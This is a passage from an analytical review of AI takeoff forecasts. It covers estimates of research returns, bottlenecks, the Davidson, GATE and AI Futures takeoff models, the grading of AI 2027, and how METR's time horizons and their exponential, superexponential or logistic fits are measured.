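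The larger problem is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some innovations help much more at large scale, and that better training data may explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. An estimate of *r* may therefore credit software with gains that depended on ever larger training runs, which wouldn't be available in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, adding only labor cuts the effective *r* to a third of its value. An estimate of 1.89 would then become 0.63, and every central estimate in the table would fall below 1.

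The estimates could also err in the other direction. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat better AI researchers as merely more AI researchers, although a thousand mediocre scientists may not replace one brilliant one.

In November 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (reported in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ.

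Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much each gain in capability adds to research. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself without more people or chips if each extra point on the ECI raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which its models gained 16 points, an average of 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true average even lower.

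An average can hide a recent change, though. If AI had contributed nothing during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, the recent effect would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers an explosion somewhat more likely now that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Because this happened without faster growth in computing power, he rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labor hardly helps. A bottleneck could still appear later, and he thinks the question "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, an abrupt change that would happen once and not compound.

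### When AI becomes reliable or cheap enough

AI can also replace people suddenly without any feedback loop, because a firm often has to choose one or the other for a job. Suppose a job has *n* steps and AI gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the rest. It gets the whole job right with probability *p*^*n*, so the expected cost of using it is

*c* + (1 − *p*^*n*) × *F*

where *c* is the price of running the AI and *F* is the cost of finding and repairing a failure. The firm saves money by switching once this falls below what it pays a person.

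Take a job of 100 steps that a person does reliably for $500. Running the AI costs $20, and a failure costs $1,000.

| Errors per step | Chance the whole job is right | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | $887 |
| 1% | 37% | $654 |
| 0.5% | 61% | $414 |
| 0.25% | 78% | $241 |

If the error rate halves every year, AI gets steadily better, but the person keeps the job for the first two rows and loses it in the third. Falling prices can have the same effect. At 0.5 percent errors, failures cost $394 on average, so the firm should switch as soon as running the AI costs less than $106. Firms have different costs, so they won't all switch at once. The change will be more abrupt if their costs are similar.

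A firm could keep someone to supervise the AI, but this may smooth the change only up to a point. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who don't notice how much their own information overlaps with the AI's, and so count the same evidence twice. In this model, past a certain level of ability, the AI decides better alone than with a person's help. That level would be higher if people learned to correct for the overlap.

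Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Models improved fairly smoothly over this period, with METR's time horizons doubling every three to four months since 2024. Figures from only two dates don't show how sudden the change was, and some of the delay before it may have come from the company learning to use its own tools.

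This case also shows the limits of what can be inferred from an abrupt replacement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR estimates the company's overall speed-up at only about twofold. Writing code crossed a threshold, while the rest of the research process evidently sped up much less.

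### The work between the tasks

Narayanan expects this pattern to continue. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but in his July 2026 keynote he argued that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even if AI did every task, he argued, the hard-to-specify work between tasks would leave a human bottleneck. He welcomes this because it gives people points at which to check what AI is doing.

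If the work between tasks is rigid and takes a share *s* of researchers' time, the formula for the last human tasks implies that automating every task can speed up research by at most 1/*s*. Narayanan gives no value for *s*. At 50 percent, research could only double its speed, but at 5 percent it could go twenty times as fast with the human bottleneck still in place. The share could also grow, since faster AI gives people more results to judge. Chen and Stratton found that extra code piled up in review, which suggests that this happens in ordinary software firms.

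Narayanan also makes an argument that applies even if AI does all the work. By most measures, science has been slowing down even as individual researchers become more productive, and he thinks AI could make this worse because everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. This would lower λ in the research equation. With β at 0.83, λ = 1 gives the *r* of 1.2 used above, but if a million copies of one model duplicate enough of each other's work to lower λ to 0.6, *r* falls to 0.72 and the explosion dies out.

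Research in Tadepalli's model never becomes fully automatic, but it can still explode despite the human bottleneck if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. At that rate, a human share of 50 percent would fall to 20 percent after one doubling, 8 percent after two and about 3 percent after three. Even with rigid tasks, the ceiling on the speed-up would rise from 2 to about 31 over those three doublings.

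Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has to improve fast enough to supply more and more AI researchers. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he doesn't treat that figure as the probability of an explosion.

This reply works only if the remaining work differs from the automated work mainly in length. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that AI can do everything up to a certain length. But the remaining work Narayanan describes, such as noticing that a project addresses the wrong question, may take only minutes. An AI that can do longer tasks wouldn't necessarily be better at this.

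Another reply is that companies may give AI work that people still do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that this can be cheapest when a step lies in the middle of a chain of AI steps. Suppose a person does a step for $10 and AI does it for $15, including the cost of its mistakes, but every handover between AI and a person costs $4. Using the person requires two handovers, which brings the total to $18, so AI gets the step. In the paper's data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighboring ones. This weakens the idea that people will keep whatever they are better at, but it applies only to steps that AI can do at all.

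The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, doubts that AI research needs much judgment that can't be spelled out. He thinks it resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to superhuman within a few years because it could practice on problems with checkable answers. The proofs of 2026 make his view harder to dismiss than it was a year earlier. His argument is strongest for work such as making a training program run faster. A computer can't check which abilities are worth developing, so Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress on checkable tasks is likely to accelerate before progress on broader abilities does.

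Chan and colleagues think hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion, but they concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow research. Narayanan's position lacks the same data. The two sides disagree largely about how much work lies between the tasks and whether that amount is shrinking, and neither has measured it.

### What earlier data could reveal

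A company could measure the share of work that people still do by recording how its researchers spend all their hours, including those that belong to no listed task. Suppose people do half of the work today. In one world, their share halves every year, to 25 percent and then 12.5. In a second world, 20 percent of the work always stays with people and only the share above that floor halves, so the total falls to 35 percent and then 27.5. If tasks are rigid, the greatest possible speed-up after two years is 8 times in the first world and 3.6 times in the second. Two years of good records would be enough to distinguish the two worlds, if the threshold is at least two years away.

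Anthropic's chart is a start, but it can't serve this purpose. It covers 378 categories of task, so it may miss work that falls between them, and the company hasn't published the list of categories.

A company could test whether extra AI labor still helps by giving some teams much more of it than others while holding everything else fixed. If research speeds up in proportion, there is no sign yet of a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows that division, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power spent on internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

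The most useful number to know about the feedback loop is the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where the rate was slowest, and in 85 percent of the fifth where it was fastest.

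Past growth rates, however precisely measured, come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. This could show whether researchers keep finding good ideas when computing power doesn't grow, and a company could run the experiment long before AI has automated its research.

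## When quantitative takeoff models begin to diverge

Until companies run such experiments, forecasters must estimate the missing numbers and simulate the results. Several detailed models now do this, and each can produce a slow or fast takeoff depending on its settings. Comparing a model's slow and fast runs suggests roughly when observers could start to tell from the data which path the world is on.

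### Four models

Tom Davidson built the oldest of these, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023. It centers on effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. He split AI research into many tasks and assumed AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows.

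Takeoff speed depends heavily on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year without any help from AI, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross and a ten-million-fold gap takes seven. Davidson expected it to take about three years to cross the gap and AGI to arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a newer model from the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that computing power and software have both since improved faster than he assumed. With updated inputs, his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

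Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects AI to the wider economy. Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, which pays for more investment. The model therefore calculates spending on AI rather than just assuming it. With median settings, it gives AGI in 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims these models are good guides to what happens after AI fully automates AI research.

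The AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with the brain and extrapolated METR's time horizons instead. Its model, in simplified form, is

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency (*S*)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × research effort

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Experiment throughput combines coding labor and computing power, which can partly replace each other (σ is about 0.87 in the median case). Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The first version of the model assumed that top researchers get 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher, and that AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.

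Whether the outcome is slow or fast depends largely on AI's research taste. Suppose each doubling of effective compute raises that taste by *m* doublings. Once AI does all the research, better taste alone can make progress accelerate if *m* is greater than β. With Eli Lifland's settings from December 2025, better taste wasn't enough in the median case, where each doubling of AI's boost to research took 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. In 17 percent, doubling times shrank at least as sharply as in the older model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

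Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model progress from the day AI can replace all human AI researchers, assuming no extra chips. Their model has four inputs: the initial speed-up (estimated at 2 to 32 times), the returns parameter *r*, the penalty for doing research in parallel, and the distance to the physical limits of software (estimated at 6 to 16 factors of ten). They estimate roughly a 60 percent chance of at least three years of ordinary progress within one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. The paper counts three years of progress as a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which has been growing about tenfold a year.

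This last model gives no forecast for the years before full automation, so observations from those years can separate its fast runs from its slow ones only if they change our estimate of an input such as *r*.

### Where a slow run and a fast run part

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo tried different settings in the AI Futures Project's model to see how they changed the arrival date of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. If time horizons grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, his settings put this milestone around 2029. Ordinary exponential growth put it in 2034, and exponential growth with a shorter doubling time of about four months put it in 2030.

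Those runs show when a milestone arrives, but not when the data would first reveal which run is right. The following calculation is illustrative. It borrows one assumption from a later version of the model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): AI's boost to research grows roughly exponentially with capability. It leaves out nearly everything else. Let *K* be capability, counted in years of progress at the old pace, and *P* the current pace as a multiple of the old one. Then

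*P* = d*K*/d*t* = 1 + 0.7 × 2^(*K*/*d*)

where *d* is how much progress it takes to double AI's boost. Both runs start in November 2026 with *K* = 0 and *P* = 1.7, which is what Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. In the fast run, *d* is two years' worth of progress. In the slow run, new bottlenecks cancel every further gain, so the pace stays at 1.7.

Two more assumptions link capability to things people can observe. The first is that the time horizon doubles each time AI makes as much progress as it made in seven months at the old pace. The second is that AI adds 0.5 percent a year to economic output at today's pace of progress, and more if progress speeds up. The 0.5 percent figure is close to what executives expect for their own firms.

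| Date | Pace, slow run | Pace, fast run | Time horizon, fast run divided by slow | Extra economic output in the fast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | none |
| May 2027 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.02% |
| November 2027 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.08% |
| May 2028 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.2% |
| November 2028 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 12 | 0.6% |

In December 2027, research speed-up becomes the first of these to differ between the two runs by more than its measurement error. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at about 2 but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so the error is about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

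If the error on time horizons is a factor of two, the models' predictions separate in early 2028, assuming anyone can still measure horizons by then. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have practically given up measuring them by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to test on people. We might then be unable to tell whether horizons are growing steadily or shooting upward.

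Economic output diverges much later. If statisticians can detect a difference of 1 percent, they could tell the runs apart in early 2029. By then, research in the fast run is already about ten times as fast as before AI, and the equation gives an infinite pace only a few months later. If firms need two years to put new capabilities to use, the difference in output doesn't reach 1 percent until early 2031.

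Compute spending never differs between the runs, because the AI Futures Project's model takes growth in computing power as an input. It could in *GATE*, where a richer economy invests more in AI. AI companies' revenue might also give an early sign. If it grows sixfold a year at today's pace and follows capability exactly, it will have grown sixfold by November 2027 in the slow run and eightfold in the fast one. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers, so a difference of that size could easily have another cause.

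These dates depend on the two settings chosen, and they get later as the settings get closer together. If AI's boost also grows in the slow run, but takes four years' worth of progress to double, the difference in research speed doesn't exceed the measurement error until about May 2028.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its creator, the AI Futures Project, to grade them. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress through the end of 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

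The individual results varied a lot:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecast for the benchmark started from 72 percent, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one.

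Averaging such different things involves judgment. The AI Futures Project averaged over categories and got between 58 and 66 percent, depending on the method. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. The project preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

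The same measure could appear behind or slightly ahead of the forecast, depending on which version of the forecast was used. The time horizon at 80 percent success was moving at 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph the group published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a corrected path, the pace was 104 percent.

The newer model made the comparison even harder. If AI progresses at the scenario's speed, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026 in the original model, but about a working year, roughly 17 times as long, in the newer one. The same measurement could therefore be on schedule under the original model and far behind schedule under the newer one.

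The worst score was for how much AI speeds up software research, at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Much of the shortfall came from a revised starting point, so the score is weaker evidence against the abrupt view's main claim than it seems. As an invented example, suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.15 to 1.35 over the year, and the forecasters later decided that it rose from 1.03 to 1.18. The gain is 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, or 15 percent, when measured from the original starting point, but 0.15, or 75 percent, when measured from the revised one. The AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

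By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the February assessment, had raised the overall figure to about 75 percent. The August update gave 70 to 90 percent. Part of the change may come from which predictions were counted, since the August figure left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the one that had been badly wrong.

The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. By August 2026 the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, as measured by the survey chosen for the purpose. The race between American companies was also closer than predicted, with leads of two months or less instead of three to nine. None of this is much evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, because the scenario mostly extended existing trends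 through 2026. The AI Futures Project doubted that data through the end of 2026 would settle whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### How a scenario can be ahead and behind at once

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

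The scenario had been published 19 months earlier, in April 2025. Being five months ahead after 19 months means progress ran at about 126 percent of the scenario's pace, on a measure close to the one that had scored 17 percent in February. The February grades covered data only through 2025, and much of the acceleration seems to have come later. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model with a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, rising to 1.7 in November.

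The two measures also differ. The February grade was for software research and used the group's own guess about the speed-up, while the November figure is for overall progress at one company and comes from an outside assessment that relied heavily on confidential data. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The size of a speed-up from AI depends on whether it is measured in overall progress, algorithmic progress or labor. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress without extra computing power requires algorithmic progress to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four- to ninefold once she allows for uncertainty. After months of fast progress it has to be higher still, because ideas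 get harder to find, and she guesses about tenfold. The same company could therefore report that AI makes its progress 2 times as fast or its researchers 10 times as fast, and both could be true.

A rough check suggests that the five-month lead is uncertain. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithmic progress is 2.4 times as fast as before. *AI 2027* puts this multiplier at 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so reality would be about two months ahead of the scenario, not five. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.5. The scenario reached that level in early 2026, which would put reality more than half a year behind.

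Other data put the world much further behind the original scenario. Naam found that the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, which would take more than two years at four months per doubling. But the scenario's horizon describes performance on tasks like METR's, while the companies measured success on messier work. Both results could be right if AI greatly speeds up research by doing short tasks while people still handle the long ones.

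The research speed-up is more useful than the overall grade for choosing between the two views, since both allowed for better benchmark scores and rising revenue. But the speed-up surprised the abrupt camp too. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 percent. If the chance under the gradual view would have been 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is at most 4. That would be strong evidence by the standards of this debate, but only if METR's estimate is right, and a result so improbable also suggests that something is wrong with the model.

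Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also reran the model and kept only the simulations in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. Half of these produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but if it isn't, the filter may keep the most extreme settings because they match a result that had some other cause. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

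### Objections to the models

Critics argue that the assumed shape of a curve can determine the result before any data go in. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, and the first takes 4.5 months. Infinitely many doublings then take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one day, because the date depends only on the first doubling time and the assumed 10 percent. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last instead, the total is 90 months.

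The AI Futures Project replies that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon should become infinite at some point. That's a good reason to doubt that plain exponential growth will last forever, but we can't use it to predict when that growth will end. The group's model also lets users choose an exponential curve.

By August 2026, it was giving more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. If the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, it will take 21 months to reach that level. This calculation doesn't require the measure to become infinite, but it still assumes that the doubling time holds. If each doubling took ten months instead, it would take three and a half years.

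Kokotajlo based the five-month doubling time partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own gains. Staff may well exaggerate, but if they always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. The estimate would be wrong if they exaggerated more as AI became more impressive.

In the December 2025 simulations, fast takeoffs were more common after an early start. Among the simulations that reached superhuman coding in 2027, 35 percent had doublings that shortened at least as sharply as in the older *AI 2027* model, compared with 17 percent of all simulations. Within the model, reaching superhuman coding that early therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favor of such a takeoff. But the modelers built in part of this connection by assuming that coding ability and research taste improve together. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection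 was right. He thought a later start might bring a faster takeoff because more computing power would be available by then.

A second objection is that the models have too many adjustable settings. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), for example, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Starting from an illustrative horizon of one hour and assuming steady exponential growth, the old values give a wait of 69 months and the new ones 44. About six months of that difference comes from the changed requirement.

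In August, Kokotajlo found it reassuring that forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he had chosen the main settings for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings.

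The modelers' best defense is that people who forecast without a model also rely on guesses, which are harder for others to see or change. Publishing the model also helped them find mistakes. The December 2025 version's median path reaches superhuman coding about five years later than that of the model behind *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it reaches that level, partly because the old model had a bug and didn't properly account for diminishing returns. To its credit, the group said that such improvements had changed its views more than new data had, but this also means that another correction to the model could change the forecast more than a year of observations would.

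The last group of objections concerns bottlenecks that the models leave out. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to train a new AI with better methods. Including it made takeoff somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave each simulated takeoff a 25 percent chance of having to last at least six months, to allow for delays nobody has thought of. The model still assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks a shortage of data would delay an automated coder, so he lengthens his forecast. But the model also omits AI's ability to speed up the design and production of chips, and including that would make long takeoffs less likely.

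Forethought's model has similar gaps. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, which AI researchers with small budgets for experiments might never discover. Davidson doubts that a lack of data would prevent an explosion. Tillman questions one estimate of how far software could improve, because it implies that an ideal brain could be the size of a honeybee's if it learned for a million years. Under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson told another critic that his estimates of the limits were especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would also make very dramatic explosions more likely.

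The most important omission for the gradual view is what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures Project translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. As Tadepalli points out, METR's assessment gives people who expect this later step to be slow no reason to change their minds, because it covers only the automation of AI research.

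## Telling exponential, superexponential and logistic growth apart

When Kokotajlo switched the AI Futures Project's model from exponential to superexponential growth in time horizons, his forecast for an automated coder moved from 2034 to 2029. Someone who expects progress to level off soon would use a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. On that curve, an automated coder might never arrive. We mostly can't tell yet from past scores which curve is right.

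### Three formulas

Let *H* be the time horizon at time *t*. Then the three curves are

exponential: *H* = *H*₀ × e^(*gt*)

hyperbolic: *H* = *C* / (*T* − *t*)

logistic: *H* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*g*(*t* − *m*)))

On the exponential curve, the growth rate *g* never changes, so every doubling takes the same time.

The best-known form of superexponential growth is the hyperbolic curve, in which the horizon is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*) and becomes infinite at date *T*. The growth rate, also 1/(*T* − *t*), rises as *T* approaches, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Raising *T* − *t* in the horizon formula to a power greater than 1 makes doubling times shrink more slowly. With a power of about 6.6, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

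On the logistic curve, *K* is the ceiling and the growth rate is *g* × (1 − *H*/*K*), which starts near *g* and falls toward zero. The date *m* is the inflection point, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest in hours per month.

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, *E* = *K* × e^(*g*(*t* − *m*)), which is the path it would have followed without a ceiling. Substituting *E* into the logistic formula gives *H* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*K*), and from this it follows that

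(*E* − *H*) / *E* = *H* / *K*

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially approximates by a percentage exactly equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling, it is 5 percent below the exponential.

| Time, in doublings of the exponential | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before inflection | 11% | 1.1 |
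| 2 before | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1 before | 33% | 1.5 |
| At inflection | 50% | 2 |
| 1 after | 67% | 3 |
| 2 after | 80% | 5 |

If we know each horizon only to within a factor of two, the gap between logistic and exponential growth exceeds the error only once the logistic curve reaches its inflection point. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster a year before that point would see a shortfall of 11 percent, which is far too small to notice.

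The table is somewhat optimistic because it assumes we know the matching exponential. A forecaster has to estimate it from the same data, and if growth is slowing, the fitted exponential will have a lower growth rate and stay closer to the data. Averaging over many AI models reduces random error, but some error is common to all of them because they attempt the same tasks.

Estimating the ceiling is harder still. By the formula above, *K* is the current horizon divided by the shortfall. With a horizon of 10 hours, a measured shortfall of 10 percent gives a ceiling of 100 hours, 5 percent gives 200, and 1 percent gives 1,000. If the measurement comes out slightly above the exponential, the formula gives no ceiling. Small differences early in the curve therefore lead to very different ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data.

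Superexponential growth is a little easier to detect. Suppose an exponential horizon doubles every four months, while on a superexponential path the first doubling also takes four months but each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The two paths differ by 3 percent after six months, by 31 percent after a year and by a factor of two after 17 months. The superexponential path becomes infinite at month 40, so in this example observers would get nearly two years of warning after the paths differ by a factor of two, as long as they could still measure the horizon.

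Epidemiologists have the same trouble forecasting the peak of an outbreak. In the simplest models, the total number of infections follows a logistic curve, and new infections peak at its inflection point. For example, infections might at first double every three days in two towns, one with 10,000 people who can catch the disease and one with 100,000. When each town has had 500 infections, the total is 5 percent below the exponential curve in the small town and 0.5 percent below it in the large one. Irregular reporting could easily hide that difference, even though the small town is about 13 days from its peak and the large one is about 23 days away.

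Forecasters can better estimate where an epidemic will level off if they have information besides case counts, such as how many people live in the town and how many are already immune. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The level can also change. It falls when people start staying at home during an epidemic, and a new training method may raise the limit of what AI models can do before anyone has seen the old one.

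### How METR estimates a time horizon

The factor of two comes from how METR measures the length of a task, which is the geometric mean of the times people needed when they succeeded. These people are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that about four people usually attempted each task. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable time and used an expert's estimate instead.

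Each AI then tries every task about six times, and METR fits the equation

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β × log₂(task length)

where *p* is the probability of success. (This is a logistic curve as well, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer and has nothing to do with growth over time.) The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the fitted *p* equals one half. METR plots the horizons against release dates, and a straight line through their logarithms gives the doubling time.

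Six attempts at a task provide less information than six independent attempts would, because an AI tends to pass or fail a task consistently. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that with independent attempts, about 60 percent of the sets of six would be all successes or all failures. The real figure is 83 percent. The number of tasks therefore matters more than the number of attempts, and long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of those.

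This scarcity widens the intervals for the best AIs. Suppose an AI's odds of success halve whenever tasks get twice as long, and that all 31 long tasks take 12 hours. Its horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, is then 12 hours multiplied by the ratio of its successes to its failures on those tasks. Solving 20 of them instead of 17 raises the horizon from 15 hours to 22, while solving 28 instead of 25 raises it from 50 hours to 112. Estimating the horizon requires failures, and the best AIs now fail few of the tasks.

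Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the task set, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

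Scores near the top also depend more on statistical choices. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modeling assumptions that correcting a mistake in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme estimates, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons, at least against errors in the human task times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time stays the same if an error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, but it would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that the public data can't rule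 out one error of this second kind, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

Changing the tasks does affect the slope. For models since 2023, METR's old set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the January set gave 131. On the January set, GPT-5's horizon was 55 percent longer, while that of one early version of GPT-4 was less than half as long. The new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error, but extending both trends for two years gives horizons that differ by a factor of more than two.

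A good fit doesn't settle the matter either, because an exponential can fit six years of data closely even if growth speeds up near the end. In the data behind *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons explained 98 percent of the variation. METR concluded that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. On the January tasks, the fit for the whole period since 2019 gave a doubling time of 196 days, but a fit to only the models released since 2024 gave 89 days, which is more than twice as fast.

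### A logistic curve that dated its own ceiling

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) directly challenged METR's preference for the exponential. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best of its time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper's publication. If that is right, AI progress had already passed its fastest point without readers of METR's chart noticing.

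They don't state the ceiling, but the inflection date implies one. METR's estimate was 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the horizon at the inflection point was a little over 100 minutes. The ceiling is twice that horizon, about three and a half hours.

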